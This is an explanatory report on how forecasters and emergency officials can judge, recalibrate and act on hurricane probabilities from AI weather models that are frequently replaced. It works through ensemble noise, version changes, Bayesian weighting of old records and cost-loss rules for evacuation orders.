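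Forecasters can also pool recent runs, which reduces sampling noise but mixes in old information. When the probability is near 30 per cent, two 50-member runs typically differ by about 9 points through sampling alone. Averaging the latest two gives a better estimate than the latest run alone only if the real probability typically changes by less than that between runs. With 1,000 members the limit is about 2 points, so pooling will often make the estimate worse.

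An ensemble will also tend to jump from one run to the next if its initial conditions vary too little, as Richardson and colleagues point out. The published example code for WeatherNext Cyclones starts every member from the same state, so an error in that state could move all 1,000 members together. This may have contributed to the jumps for Lowell. Pooling runs from different starting times could help with such errors. So could combining different models, which Richardson and colleagues recommend.

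Finally, the agency can publish the reason for each change. Officials can then distinguish a change in the risk, such as a rise from 30 to 45 per cent because an aircraft found the storm further east, from a rise that occurred because last night's run had few members. They also need to know if the agency has replaced the model, because the probability could then change without any new weather data.

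### Do changing forecasts lose people's trust?

Burgeno and Joslyn tested this in three experiments with psychology students. Participants advised schools whether to close on Wednesday, using snow forecasts from Monday and Tuesday. Closing made sense if they expected at least six inches. Some forecasts changed between the two days, and some turned out to be wrong. Participants rated their trust on a six-point scale after seeing how much snow fell. The effects below are in standard deviations:

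| Experiment (participants) | Loss of trust from inconsistency | Loss of trust from error | Trust if the forecast changed but was right | Trust if it stayed the same but was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (363) | 0.24 | 0.79 | 3.25 | 2.96 |
| 2 (162) | 0.34 | 0.69 | 3.29 | 3.10 |
| 3 (158) | 0.61 | 0.79 | 3.21 | 3.11 |

Error reduced trust more than inconsistency did in every experiment, and Burgeno and Joslyn advise forecasters not to sacrifice accuracy for consistency. The third experiment supports that advice less strongly. It was the only one in which every change crossed the six-inch line and so reversed the sensible decision, which is the kind of change an evacuation planner worries about most. Inconsistency reduced trust much more in that experiment than in the others, and the difference between the last two columns was not statistically significant.

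Participants handled the changes in the forecast well. In the first experiment, Tuesday's forecast influenced their own estimates about seven times as much as Monday's did. In the second, when Tuesday's forecast was four inches, they closed schools 23 per cent of the time if it had changed since Monday and 9 per cent if it had not. They seem to have taken the change as a sign of uncertainty.

In a later experiment from the same laboratory, which used pairs of forecasts based on historical records, inconsistency raised trust instead of lowering it. Adding a probability to the forecast made errors less damaging and led to better decisions. The effect of inconsistency therefore seems to depend on the task, while errors reduced trust in every experiment.

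None of these students had to decide whether to leave their own homes. Each also saw only one revision per storm, whereas a hurricane forecast may change 20 times in five days. Changes in evacuation orders may matter more than changes in the forecast. Burgeno and Joslyn cite field research on Hurricane Katrina in 2005 that linked conflicting evacuation orders to African American residents seeing the storm as less severe and not evacuating.

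## Can a probability be trusted after the model is replaced?

A good record from the old model version is some reason to trust the new one. How strong a reason depends on what changed and how similarly the two versions behave. Developers have been replacing AI weather models about once a year, so a version rarely runs long enough to build up a useful record on hurricanes.

### Two years of new versions

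Google DeepMind's hurricane models and AIFS, ECMWF's AI model, both changed several times between February 2025 and September 2026:

| Date | System | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 25 February 2025 | AIFS | The single-forecast version enters regular service |
| 12 June 2025 | DeepMind | WeatherNext Cyclones goes live, with 50 members |
| 1 July 2025 | AIFS | The first ensemble version enters service, with 51 members |
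| 27 August 2025 | AIFS | Version 1.1 of the single forecast corrects a fault in its rain forecasts |
| 25 September 2025 | DeepMind | A new storm tracker replaces the old one |
| October 2025 | DeepMind | WeatherNext 2, a later update, enters service |
| 12 May 2026 | AIFS | Version 2 of both the single forecast and the ensemble |
| By June 2026 | DeepMind | The hurricane ensemble grows to as many as 1,000 members |
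| 31 August 2026 | DeepMind | WeatherNext 3 launches, with 64 members |

*An update to ECMWF’s machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) gives the dates for the single AIFS forecast, and ECMWF (2025) announced the ensemble on the day it started. The first ensemble version ran for just over ten months and did not cover a full Atlantic hurricane season, which runs from June to November. Version 2 covered a full season, but the Atlantic had only one hurricane that year. ECMWF (2026) tentatively scheduled version 3 for the last quarter of 2026.

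A model's name doesn't reliably identify its version. Google's *Release notes* (2026) date WeatherNext 2 to June 2025, Google DeepMind says it entered service in October, and Google's *WeatherNext 2* (2025) announced it on 17 November. The National Hurricane Center used the same label, GDMI, for DeepMind's ensemble mean in 2025 and 2026, although the tracker and ensemble size had changed. The release notes list neither change. By 10 September 2026, Local 10 was also showing storm tracks from an experimental WeatherNext 3 ensemble. An official who asks for "DeepMind's record" could therefore get results from several systems.

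The tracker is the program that turns the network's output into a storm's path, strength and size. The old tracker averaged over nearby grid points, which smoothed the results. Alet and colleagues rescored the 2025 season with each tracker, using the same network. The new tracker improved forecasts of strength noticeably and forecasts of how far the damaging winds extend greatly. A town's forecast chance of hurricane-force wind depends on both, so it could have changed when the tracker was replaced on 25 September, even if the weather and the network stayed the same. Cangialosi and colleagues' audit combines results from both trackers in its 2025 scores.

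The source of the official wind speed probabilities may also change. They now come from 1,000 storms simulated by a statistical model, but Local 10 reported in June 2026 that NOAA and Google were experimenting with using DeepMind's 1,000 ensemble members to calculate them. Residents would see a familiar map based on different simulations.

### Better initial conditions can make an AI forecast worse

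On 12 May 2026 ECMWF also upgraded its physics-based model and the system that estimates the current state of the atmosphere. ECMWF knew the new initial conditions were more accurate, but AIFS forecasts that started from them were significantly worse. Clare, Hahner and colleagues report in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that the old AIFS version's errors in temperature near the ground grew by up to 20 per cent.

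Correcting a fault in the input data can make an AI model's forecasts worse, because the model has learned to compensate for that fault in training. Suppose the old initial conditions made the sea in one region half a degree too cool. The model would learn to forecast stronger storms there than the recorded temperature would normally produce. If an upgrade corrects the temperature, the model will still make the same adjustment and forecast storms that are too strong.

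ECMWF solved most of the problem by retraining. *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* (Chantry, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two attempts, both with only five months of test data from the upgraded system. Training on those months alone in a final step worked poorly, because the model either fitted them too closely or failed to learn the new patterns. Mixing them with older data worked better, but Arctic temperature errors were still up to 30 per cent larger than before the upgrade when the researchers scored each version against its own initial conditions. The forecasts had worsened less when compared with real measurements. Temperature forecasts also got worse in parts of the tropics, where ECMWF had changed how the system simulates the interaction between ocean and atmosphere.

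DeepMind's models use ECMWF's initial conditions too. Google's *Model deprecation* warns that WeatherNext 2 may have lost accuracy after 12 May, and says that WeatherNext 3 is unaffected because its training included data from the upgraded system. Any loss in hurricane track forecasts was probably small, since DeepMind's model still beat the official forecast in early September. Nobody has published the same comparison for its wind probabilities. WeatherNext Cyclones uses sea surface temperature as an input, which affects a hurricane's strength, so an auditor should check the wind probabilities first.

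ECMWF expects that future upgrades to its physics-based model will very probably require a new AIFS as well. Other developers whose models start from ECMWF's initial conditions face the same problem, and they don't control when the upgrades happen. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues say that the dependence of AI forecasts on their initial conditions is still largely unstudied. Their project asks each weather centre to run its model twice, once from its own initial conditions and once from ECMWF's, to measure the difference.

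### Frozen versions and parallel runs

An agency can freeze a version of the model by keeping its weights, code and settings fixed for a whole season, so that every storm that season adds to the same record. Outsiders can rerun a frozen version if the developer publishes it, as ECMWF has done with version 2 of the AIFS ensemble. The ensemble's forecast files also carry a version number, which changed from 1 to 2 with the upgrade.

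Freezing a model has drawbacks. According to Local 10, DeepMind's new tracker seemed to improve the forecasts before Hurricane Melissa, and a freeze until the end of November would have kept the old one in use. A frozen model is also exposed to changes in its initial conditions, which is why ECMWF replaced AIFS on the same day as its physics-based model. Someone also has to keep the old version running. ECMWF stopped running GraphCast and three other experimental AI models on 12 May 2026, and Google retired its GraphCast and GenCast forecast data on 29 July, during the hurricane season.

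In parallel running, an agency runs the new version alongside the old one before it switches, so both versions forecast the same storms. Suppose each version's track error varies from storm to storm with a standard deviation of 40 nautical miles, and the two versions' errors have a correlation of 0.9. The difference between their errors would then have a standard deviation of about 18 nautical miles if they forecast the same storms, and about 57 if they forecast different ones. With parallel running, an auditor would therefore need only about a tenth as many storms to detect a given difference between the versions.

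ECMWF began the last test phase for its May upgrade on 19 February 2026, but told users to rely only on AIFS test data from 14 April onward, which left four weeks before the upgrade. The published scorecards for the new ensemble cover January to March. All of these dates fall outside the Atlantic hurricane season, so a Florida official could have learned little about hurricanes from the test data or the scorecards.

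### Reforecasts are cheap, but most years are off limits

A reforecast can supply the missing storms by running the new version on past seasons. This takes little computing time with an AI model. WeatherNext Cyclones produces one 15-day forecast in about a minute on one of Google's AI chips. Reforecasting a six-month season, with four runs a day and 50 members per run, would take about 36,600 minutes on one chip, or less than ten hours on the 64 chips that Google DeepMind uses for its live 50-member ensemble.

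It is hard to find test storms that were not in the new model's training data. A model can do better on storms from its training data than on new ones, so testing it on those years makes its probabilities look more reliable than they are. Version 2 of the AIFS ensemble was trained on data from 1979 to 2022, then on more recent data up to the end of 2024, so 2025 is the first full hurricane season that can test it fairly. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues chose 2024 for their comparison because many AI models had been trained on data through 2022, but 2024 is too early to test this version.

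WeatherNext 3 has a similar problem. Google offers the model's past forecasts for 2026 and is adding those for 2024 and 2025. Before using them, an auditor needs to know which dates the model was trained on, especially because its training included data from after ECMWF's upgrade.

A developer can create more test years by retraining the model only on earlier data, as Alet and colleagues did for 2023 and 2024. But two networks with the same design and data can behave differently, so this tests the training method, not the exact weights that will run in the next storm.

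Reforecasts can also be easier than live forecasts. In their historical tests, Alet and colleagues started the tracker from storm positions that agencies had reviewed afterwards, while the live system has to use the estimates available during the storm. A fair test also needs initial conditions like those the model now receives. Producing these for past storms requires ECMWF's physics-based system, which takes far more computing to rerun than the AI model.

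Reforecasts, which are retrospective runs of a model, are the best way to lengthen a short record. Bröcker and colleagues point out that tests of AI models have covered at most a few years, and suggest using these runs to extend them.

### How much of the old record still counts?

Each kind of change affects the old record differently:

| Change | What the old record is still worth |
|---|---|
| More members from the same networks | Most of it, after allowing for less sampling noise |
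| New tracker | Most of it for the storm's path, much less for wind strength and size |
| New initial conditions | Unknown until someone tests the model with them |
| New trained weights | Only as much as tests of both versions support |

Even adding members to an ensemble can change its reliability diagram. Suppose a model's true probability for an event is 15 per cent. A 50-member ensemble will put that case in the 20-to-30 per cent group about one time in five, and a 1,000-member ensemble almost never will. That group therefore contains more low-risk cases in the 50-member ensemble's record than it would with 1,000 members, so events in it should be rarer.

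An auditor can use Bayesian statistics to give the old version's record less than full weight. Suppose the old version gave 100 independent forecasts of 20 to 30 per cent, and the event occurred after 25 of them. The new version has given eight such forecasts, and the event has occurred after four.

A Beta distribution describes what the auditor believes about the true rate. After a events and b non-events, Beta(a, b) has a mean of a / (a + b). If each old case counts as one fifth of a new one, the old record contributes 5 events and 15 non-events. Adding the new version's 4 events and 4 non-events gives Beta(9, 19), with a mean of 9/28, or 32 per cent.

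| Weight on the old record | Distribution | Best estimate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Beta(29, 79) | 27% | 19–36% |
| One fifth | Beta(9, 19) | 32% | 17–50% |
| None | Beta(5, 5) | 50% | 21–79% |

The last row starts from Beta(1, 1), a uniform prior that treats every rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely. The discounted record in the middle row is a power prior, which Joseph Ibrahim and Ming-Hui Chen set out in 2000.

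Four events in eight forecasts is weak evidence that the new version differs. If the true rate were still 25 per cent, four or more events would happen about 11 per cent of the time. This is a reason to keep the old record.

ECMWF's ecPoint product uses a set of decision rules to adjust rain forecasts for local conditions. ECMWF already recalibrates the product by updating these rules with each new version of the physics-based model behind it.

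### Who sets the weight?

The weight may seem arbitrary, but it corresponds to something that an agency can measure: how much the event rate typically changes from one version to the next. If that typical change is τ, the old record has n cases and the event rate is p, then

$$\text{weight}=\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{n\,\tau^2}{p(1-p)}}$$

If 100 old cases have a rate of 25 per cent, a weight of one fifth is appropriate when versions typically differ by about 9 percentage points. The weight should be about two thirds if they differ by only 3 points, and about 4 per cent if they differ by 20.

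The formula also caps the weight of the old record at p(1 − p)/τ² cases. With a typical difference τ of 9 points, the cap is about 23 cases, even if the old version made thousands of forecasts.

An agency can estimate τ by running several pairs of old and new versions of the model on the same storms and comparing the event rates in each probability group. Few such pairs exist yet, so the first estimates will rely partly on judgement.

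The agency that issues the probabilities is better placed than the developer or a county to decide how much weight to give the old model's record, ideally with an outside reviewer. The developer knows best what changed, but has an interest in carrying over a good record and dropping a bad one. A county lacks the data and the staff. The agency should set the weight in writing before the season starts, because someone choosing it during a storm could get any probability from 27 to 50 per cent from the same evidence.

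### Checking after every storm

An agency will want to check a new version after each storm, but repeating an ordinary statistical test makes a false alarm more likely. An auditor who runs a test once at the 5 per cent level has a one in 20 chance of a false alarm. Rerunning it on all the data so far after each of 20 storms, and stopping at the first alarm, raises that chance to about one in four.

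Some tests stay valid however often the auditor looks. One works like a bet against the model. The auditor starts with a score of 1 and chooses an alternative rate q before each storm. If the model's forecast is p, the score changes as follows:

$$\text{new score}=\text{old score}\times\begin{cases}q/p & \text{if the event happens}\\[4pt](1-q)/(1-p) & \text{if it does not}\end{cases}$$

If the forecasts are calibrated, the average multiplier is p × q/p + (1 − p) × (1 − q)/(1 − p), which equals 1, so the bet is fair and the score has no tendency to grow. Jean Ville proved in 1939 that the chance of such a score ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. The auditor can therefore check the score after every storm, for as long as the version runs, and raise an alarm if it reaches 20.

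In the earlier example, suppose the new version's forecasts were all 25 per cent and the auditor suspected a true rate of 50 per cent. Each event doubles the score and each non-event cuts it to two thirds. After four events and four non-events, the score is 2⁴ × (2/3)⁴, or about 3.2. It could not have reached 20 in any order, because its highest possible value was 16, after four events in a row at the start.

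The score will typically take about 21 storms to reach 20 if the true rate is 50 per cent, and about 120 if the true rate is 35 per cent and the auditor bets on that figure. The test can catch a serious fault within a season or two if the auditor pools storms from around the world, but the model may be replaced before the test catches a small one.

The auditor should use one forecast per storm, such as the one made 48 hours ahead, because successive forecasts of the same event are not separate bets. The score should restart at 1 with each new version of the model. Alexander Henzi and Johanna Ziegel published a related test for comparing two forecasters in 2022. An agency could use it to decide whether to go back to the old version.

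### When two models agree

Officials who doubt a new version may look for a second model that agrees with it. The value of that agreement depends on whether the second model adds new evidence.

Suppose past storms suggest a 10 per cent chance of dangerous surge, or odds of 1 to 9. An AI model then gives a warning signal that is four times as likely before storms that bring dangerous surge as before other storms. The odds rise to 4 to 9, or 31 per cent. A physics-based model then gives an equally strong signal. If its evidence is independent, the odds rise to 16 to 9, or 64 per cent. If it only repeats the AI model's evidence, the chance stays at 31 per cent.

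Real models lie between these extremes. If the signals follow bell curves and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the odds multiply by 4 to the power 2/(1 + ρ):

| Correlation between errors | Chance of surge |
|---|---|
| 0 | 64% |
| 0.5 | 41% |
| 0.8 | 34% |
| 1 | 31% |

In the National Weather Service interview, Hogsett called AI models new, independent guidance and said they make different types of errors from physics-based models. The forecasts for Isaias support this, since the physics-based models put the storm too far west and DeepMind's did not. But DeepMind's model and ECMWF's physics-based model start from the same initial conditions, so an error in those conditions can affect both forecasts. Forecasters should therefore use past storms to measure the correlation between the two models' errors before multiplying their odds, and measure it again after a version change.

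### Consensus forecasts and hybrid ensembles

Combining forecasts can help even when one model is clearly better. Suppose track errors, measured along one line, have a standard deviation of 60 miles for an AI model and 80 miles for a physics-based model. If the two models' errors are independent, the standard deviation is 50 miles for a simple average of the two tracks and 48 miles for the best weighted average. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the figures are 61 and 58 miles, so the simple average is slightly worse than the AI model alone.

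In 2025, HCCA, the Center's weighted and bias-corrected consensus, had smaller Atlantic track errors than the other main consensus aids at every range. But from 2023 to 2025, TVCA, which simply averages its models, was about as accurate as HCCA, and slightly more accurate at long range. Cangialosi and colleagues' results suggest that elaborate weights add little accuracy over several years.

A simple average also has no weights or corrections to go out of date. If an old version forecast storms 10 knots too weak and its replacement does not, a consensus that still adds 10 knots will forecast them too strong. HCCA updates its corrections as new results arrive, which should limit this problem. Its strength forecasts were the best available in 2026 up to early September, even though the models changed that year.

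A consensus track gives no probability, so forecasters also pool ensembles. NOAA has run a pooled ensemble called HGEFS since December 2025, with 31 members from an AI model and 31 from a physics-based one. When the ensembles differ in size, counting all members equally gives the larger one too much influence. If 120 of 1,000 AI members and 15 of 50 physics-based members forecast hurricane-force wind for a town, counting them together gives a probability of 13 per cent. Giving the two models equal weight gives 21 per cent. The weights should depend on each model's record rather than on how little computing it needs to produce each member.

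Averaging probabilities can also be too cautious. In the surge example, each model gives 31 per cent, so the average is 31 per cent even if their evidence is independent and the correct probability is 64 per cent. Roopesh Ranjan and Tilmann Gneiting proved in 2010 that a weighted average of different calibrated forecasts is never calibrated. An agency therefore has to recalibrate the pooled probability against past storms.

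Hybrid models combine AI and physics in a single forecast. In the main method, forecasters run a physics-based model and repeatedly nudge its large-scale winds and temperatures towards an AI forecast. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues explain that the hybrid gains the AI model's accuracy on large weather systems, while the physics supplies local detail and extremes. For a hurricane, the AI forecast would mainly set the steering current, and the physical equations would shape the storm's core. Because the hybrid's track follows the AI track, agreement between them is weak evidence that the AI track is right. A new version of the AI model also changes the hybrid.

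### Krzysztofowicz's Bayesian processor

Since the 1980s, Roman Krzysztofowicz of the University of Virginia has been developing a way to turn a model's forecast into a calibrated probability. His Bayesian processor separately estimates how often each outcome happens, using a long record of past weather, and how the model behaves, using a shorter record of forecasts and outcomes. When an agency replaces the model, the weather record stays valid and only the model's record needs replacing.

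In the simplest version, past winds at a place follow a bell curve with average M and standard deviation S. The model's forecasts have a bias b and an error with standard deviation σ. After a forecast x, the processor gives a new bell curve with

$$\text{average}=\frac{S^2(x-b)+\sigma^2M}{S^2+\sigma^2},\qquad \text{variance}=\frac{S^2\sigma^2}{S^2+\sigma^2}$$

A better model has a smaller σ, which moves the average closer to the corrected forecast. Suppose the peak wind at a town has averaged 60 knots in nearby storms, with a standard deviation of 15 knots, and a model now forecasts 75 knots.

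| The model's record | Chance of at least 64 knots |
|---|---|
| No bias, typical error of 10 knots | 78% |
| Forecasts 5 knots too weak, typical error of 10 knots | 88% |
| No bias, typical error of 20 knots | 55% |
| No useful skill | 39%, the rate in past storms |

The same forecast of 75 knots can therefore mean very different risks under different model versions. The method also gives a sensible answer for an untested version, because the probability moves towards the historical rate if the agency assumes a large error. With two models, the agency can include the correlation between their errors so that the processor does not count shared evidence twice.

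The method still needs forecasts and outcomes for the new version of the model, so the agency still needs reforecasts. A short record can also give a misleading estimate of the bias, and a bell curve fits the strongest winds poorly. More advanced versions of the method transform the data to handle other shapes, but they cannot make up for storms missing from the record.

### Do users lose trust when a model changes?

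No published experiment seems to have tested how a change of model version affects trust among weather forecasters, emergency managers or residents. The closest evidence, which is indirect, is that the Center kept relying on DeepMind's model in 2026 after changes to the model's tracker and ensemble. But the model was also the most accurate available, and nobody knows how the Center's forecasters would have reacted to a bad miss soon after an upgrade.

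Meszaros reports that new models usually take years to refine, whereas DeepMind's was already one of the best by the end of its first season, in 2025. Forecasters have had little time to learn how any one version behaves. *Integrating 'Trustworthy AI' Principles into Machine Learning for Aviation Weather Forecasting* (Chitson, Fallon and colleagues, 2026) names "shifting baselines" as a challenge for using AI products over long periods, but reports no test of how users react.

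Research outside weather forecasting suggests that replacing a model with a more accurate one can lead to worse decisions. In a 2019 study, Gagan Bansal and colleagues gave participants advice from an AI system, and the participants gradually learned when it tended to be wrong. When the researchers switched to a more accurate system that made mistakes in new situations, participants' decisions could get worse because they still trusted the advice where the old system had been right.

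A hurricane forecaster could make the same mistake. Someone used to adding 25 knots to AIFS's wind forecasts because they are too low would forecast winds that are too strong if ECMWF applied the correction that Maier-Gerber and colleagues developed and the forecaster kept adding the 25 knots. An agency could test for this at its next upgrade by showing forecasters the same past storms with output from the old version and then from the new one, telling only half of them about the switch, and comparing the two groups' errors in their own wind forecasts.

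## What probability justifies an evacuation order, and when?

An evacuation order makes sense when the probability of the danger is higher than the cost of the order divided by the loss it would prevent. For a deadly storm surge, that threshold can be far below 50 per cent, so sensible officials will often order evacuations for storms that miss. They also have to decide when to give the order, because later forecasts are usually more accurate but leave less time to evacuate.

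### The cost-loss rule

Let C be the cost of the order, including lost wages and business, hotel rooms, police overtime and any harm from moving people. L is the loss the order would prevent if dangerous water came, and p is the chance that it comes. Officials who give the order pay C whether or not the water arrives. If they don't, they lose L with probability p, which averages pL. Ordering is therefore cheaper on average when

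$$C<pL,\quad\text{or}\quad p>\frac{C}{L}$$

Suppose an order costs 150 and would prevent a loss of 1,000, in any unit that covers both, so the cost-loss ratio is 15 per cent. If the chance of danger is 20 per cent, doing nothing loses 200 on average, so the order saves a net 50. If the chance is 10 per cent, the order costs 50 more than the average loss it prevents. The loss excludes damage to houses, because an evacuation cannot prevent it.

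The rule rests on several assumptions:

- The probability must be for the event that causes the loss. National Academies' *Hurricane Elena, Gulf Coast* (1991) describes public advisories that gave the chance of a storm's centre passing within 65 miles of a town, for example 37 per cent for Apalachicola and 18 per cent for Tampa. Both figures are above 15 per cent. But if only a third of such passes brought dangerous water to Tampa, the relevant chance there would be 6 per cent, too low for an order.
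- The official has only two options and decides once. Real officials can evacuate one zone, open shelters, or wait six hours.
- Only the average loss matters. A loss of 1,000 in one storm counts the same as a loss of 100 in each of ten.
- The order works as planned. If many people stay, L falls. C falls too, but usually by less, because the county has already paid for buses and police.

### When the ensemble gives 5 per cent and the true chance is 20

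An overconfident ensemble can lead an official who follows the rule to withhold a needed order. If the ensemble gives 5 per cent, the official compares a cost of 150 with an expected loss of 50 and does not order. If the true chance is 20 per cent, the expected loss is actually 200. Over 100 such cases, flooding occurs 20 times and never ordering costs 20,000, while ordering every time would cost 15,000.

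Suppose the danger begins at 64 knots, and the ensemble members' winds follow a bell curve with an average of 47.5 knots and a standard deviation of 10. About 5 per cent of the members reach 64 knots. For the true chance to be 20 per cent, the real standard deviation would have to be nearly 20 knots, which would make the ensemble very poor. But if the members' winds are also 5 knots too weak on average, a real standard deviation of about 14 knots is enough. The AI ensembles' gridded winds were both too weak and too narrowly spread in the 2025 storms that Chalumeau and colleagues tested.

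The same kind of error does no harm if the forecast and the true probability are on the same side of the threshold. An official who sees 30 per cent when the true probability is 45 per cent would order the evacuation at either figure. Auditors should therefore check calibration most carefully near the thresholds that officials use. If they find that danger follows 20 per cent of the forecasts that gave it a 5 per cent chance, the agency can recalibrate the forecasts and the rule will work again.

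### Order now or wait for tomorrow's forecast?

An official who does not order an evacuation today may still be able to order one tomorrow. Regnier and Harr (2006), in *A Dynamic Decision Model Applied to Hurricane Landfall*, therefore treat the choice as one between preparing now and waiting for a better forecast. In a conference paper, *Assessment of the Value of Tropical Cyclone Track Forecasts*, they write the new rule as

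$$\text{prepare now if}\quad C<pL-\text{value of waiting}$$

For example, a county expects tropical-storm-force winds in 48 hours. The chance of dangerous surge is 20 per cent, and an evacuation order costs 150 and could prevent a loss of 1,000. The next useful forecast arrives tomorrow and will either raise the chance to 50 per cent (probability 0.3) or lower it to about 7 per cent (probability 0.7). These figures are coherent because their weighted average is today's 20 per cent.

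The county's clearance time is 30 hours. An order today gets everyone out. An order tomorrow leaves 24 hours, enough for 80 per cent of people to get out if they leave at a steady rate, so it prevents 80 per cent of the loss.

1. Ordering today costs 150.
2. If the chance rises to 50 per cent, a late order costs 150 plus half of the remaining 200, which is 250. Not ordering would cost 500, so the official orders.
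3. If the chance falls to 7 per cent, not ordering costs about 71. A late order would cost about 164, so the official does not order.
4. Waiting therefore costs 0.3 × 250 + 0.7 × 71, or 125 on average.

Waiting costs 25 less than ordering now, even though the 20 per cent probability is above the 15 per cent threshold. In Regnier and Harr's rule, the value of waiting is 75, because never ordering would cost 200 and keeping the option open costs 125. The right-hand side is therefore 200 − 75 = 125, which is less than the 150 cost of ordering now, so the rule also favours waiting.

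A longer clearance time reverses the answer, because fewer people can get out after a late order:

| Clearance time | Share of loss a late order prevents | Average cost of waiting | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 100% | 95 | Wait |
| 30 hours | 80% | 125 | Wait |
| 38 hours | 63% | 150 | About equal |
| 48 hours | 50% | 170 | Order today |

Many real clearance times fall near the middle of this table. The Conversation's *The science, skill and luck behind evacuation order calls* gives worst-case figures of 29 hours for the Myrtle Beach area and 35 for the Charleston region, both in South Carolina. At 35 hours, waiting would cost about 142, barely less than ordering today. The table also assumes that people who have not got out are no worse off than if they had stayed at home. If the storm catches them on an exposed road, a late order helps less and the case for ordering early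 is stronger.

The value of waiting also depends on how much the forecast is likely to change. If tomorrow's figure will be either 15 or 25 per cent, with equal chances, waiting costs 175 in the county with a 30-hour clearance time, so the official should order the evacuation today. A 20 per cent probability can therefore justify an immediate order for one storm and a delay for another, so officials need to know how much the probability usually changes between forecasts.

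### What waiting saves, and what it costs

Regnier and Harr estimated the savings from waiting by simulating storms based on the tracks of past ones. *The Effect of Tropical Cyclone Characteristics on U.S. Landfall Probability* (Lederer, 2008) describes their method. They divided the Atlantic into one-degree squares and used 538 storms from 1950 to 2002 to calculate how likely a storm in one square was to move to each neighbouring square within six hours. In their model, preparing in time cost a tenth of the loss it would prevent, and preparing late cost more. At each step, the model compared the cost of preparing now with the average cost of waiting.

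Planning for future forecasts saved up to 6 per cent in Norfolk, Virginia, and up to 8 per cent in Galveston, Texas, compared with applying the simple cost-loss rule afresh at every forecast. The savings were largest for preparations that take 24 to 60 hours, as many evacuations do. In 10,000 simulated storms, false alarms fell by about a quarter, but slightly more storms hit an unprepared target. An official who adopts this policy needs to be ready to defend the decision to wait in the rare storm where it proves wrong.

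The savings are modest. The simulation used only a storm's position and, in some areas, its direction. A real forecast contains far more information, so the value of waiting could be higher or lower today.

Long clearance times also make frequent false alarms unavoidable. *Public Evacuation Decisions and Hurricane Track Uncertainty* (Regnier, 2008) found that if officials accept at most a 10 per cent chance of failing to evacuate in time when a hurricane does strike, at least 76 per cent of their evacuations would be false alarms, and in some places more than 90 per cent. Cutting the lead time for decisions from 72 to 48 hours in major population centres could save hundreds of millions of dollars a year on average. *What Is Six Hours Worth?* (Regnier, 2020) used official forecasts from 2014 to 2018 and found that each six-hour reduction in lead time could cut the false alarm rate by more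 than 10 per cent for some regions that decide 48 to 72 hours ahead.

Better forecasts might have a similar effect. Google DeepMind (2026) says its hurricane model can give an extra day of warning. This is based on a comparison with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, in which Alet and colleagues found that WeatherNext Cyclones could forecast 27 hours further ahead before its average track error reached 300 km.

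An evacuation planner should expect a smaller gain. In the Atlantic in 2025, the official forecast's average error reached 300 km only for forecasts made nearly five days ahead, and most counties don't have to decide until much later than that. For forecasts made two days ahead, the Center's audit implies that DeepMind's model had a lead of about seven hours over the official forecast. By Regnier's estimate, seven hours could still prevent many false alarms. But a county benefits only if the surge probabilities also become sharper, and P-Surge still spreads its simulated storms according to five years of past errors.

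Kim and Bickel point out that a county can also invest in infrastructure that speeds up evacuation, so that officials can wait longer and act on better information. In the earlier example, cutting the clearance time from 48 to 30 hours lowers the expected cost of the best choice from 150 to 125. The county could compare that saving, added up over the storms it expects, with the cost of the added roads or buses.

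### What relative economic value measures

Relative economic value compares the savings from a forecast with the savings from a perfect one:

$$V=\frac{E_{\text{no forecast}}-E_{\text{forecast}}}{E_{\text{no forecast}}-E_{\text{perfect}}}$$

Each E is an average cost. Without a forecast, the user either always acts or never acts, whichever is cheaper. With a real forecast, the researcher charges C for every order and L for every miss, as *MW-Nowcast* (2026) does for heavy rain. A perfect forecast scores 1, and a forecast that saves nothing scores 0.

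Suppose an overconfident model makes forecasts for 1,000 cases. It gives a 5 per cent chance of danger in 100 of them, and danger follows in 20. It gives a 0 per cent chance in the other 900, and danger follows in nine. An order again costs 150 and prevents a loss of 1,000.

| Policy | Orders | Misses | Total cost | Relative value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never order | 0 | 29 | 29,000 | 0 |
| Order at 15% or more | 0 | 29 | 29,000 | 0 |
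| Order at 5% or more | 100 | 9 | 24,000 | 0.20 |
| Perfect forecast | 29 | 0 | 4,350 | 1 |

Researchers usually try every threshold and report the best result, which here is 0.20. But an agency that acted on the raw probabilities at the correct threshold of 15 per cent would gain nothing from them. *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) states that this kind of score measures the most the forecasts could offer, rather than the benefit from a threshold chosen beforehand.

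On this best-threshold measure, Alet and colleagues found that WeatherNext Cyclones had substantially more value than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble at many lead times. The results cover forecasts three to ten days ahead, so they leave out the last two days, when many counties decide. The model's probabilities were fairly reliable in worldwide tests, so an agency that used them directly would probably get much of the reported value. Alet and colleagues did not publish how much, but an agency could calculate it by fixing its threshold before the season and scoring only the storms that follow.

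A forecast's value also depends on who uses it. The value peaks for users whose cost-loss ratio equals the frequency of the event, because they have the least basis for deciding what to do without a forecast. *Forecast lead time and the timing of crew deployment* (2026) applies this to power companies that use AI forecasts to decide when to send out repair crews. The peak value was 0.377 one day ahead and 0.302 five days ahead, so committing crews that early lost only about a fifth of the value.

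Officials with low cost-loss ratios need an ensemble most. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* reports tests in which a single forecast of unusual weather one day ahead was useful only to people with ratios between about 0.06 and 0.56, while the ensemble was useful for ratios from 0.01 to 0.89. A single forecast gives only a yes or a no, but someone facing a catastrophic loss may need to act when only a few ensemble members predict the event.

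The best model can also depend on the cost-loss ratio. *Assessing The Real-World Economic Value of Weather Forecasts under Compounding Extremes* (Olivetti, Messori and colleagues, 2026) compared ECMWF's single physics-based forecast with its AI model, AIFS. In some southern European cities, the physics-based forecast caught more events, which suited users with cheap protection, while AIFS gave fewer false alarms, which suited users with expensive protection.

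### Does a better forecast lead to better decisions?

Raeth and Ludwig's *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* tested whether the usual scores identify the best model for a decision. It compared two 50-member ensembles over Europe in 2021, ECMWF's physics-based ensemble and an AI ensemble called ArchesWeatherGen. For every forecast, a simulated user chose the action with the lowest expected cost, and Raeth and Ludwig then calculated what that action cost given the actual weather.

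| Task | Choice | Usual scores | Costs with the AI ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frost | Protect crops or not | Similar | 15 days ahead: up to 15% lower for hardy plants, up to 11% higher for sensitive ones |
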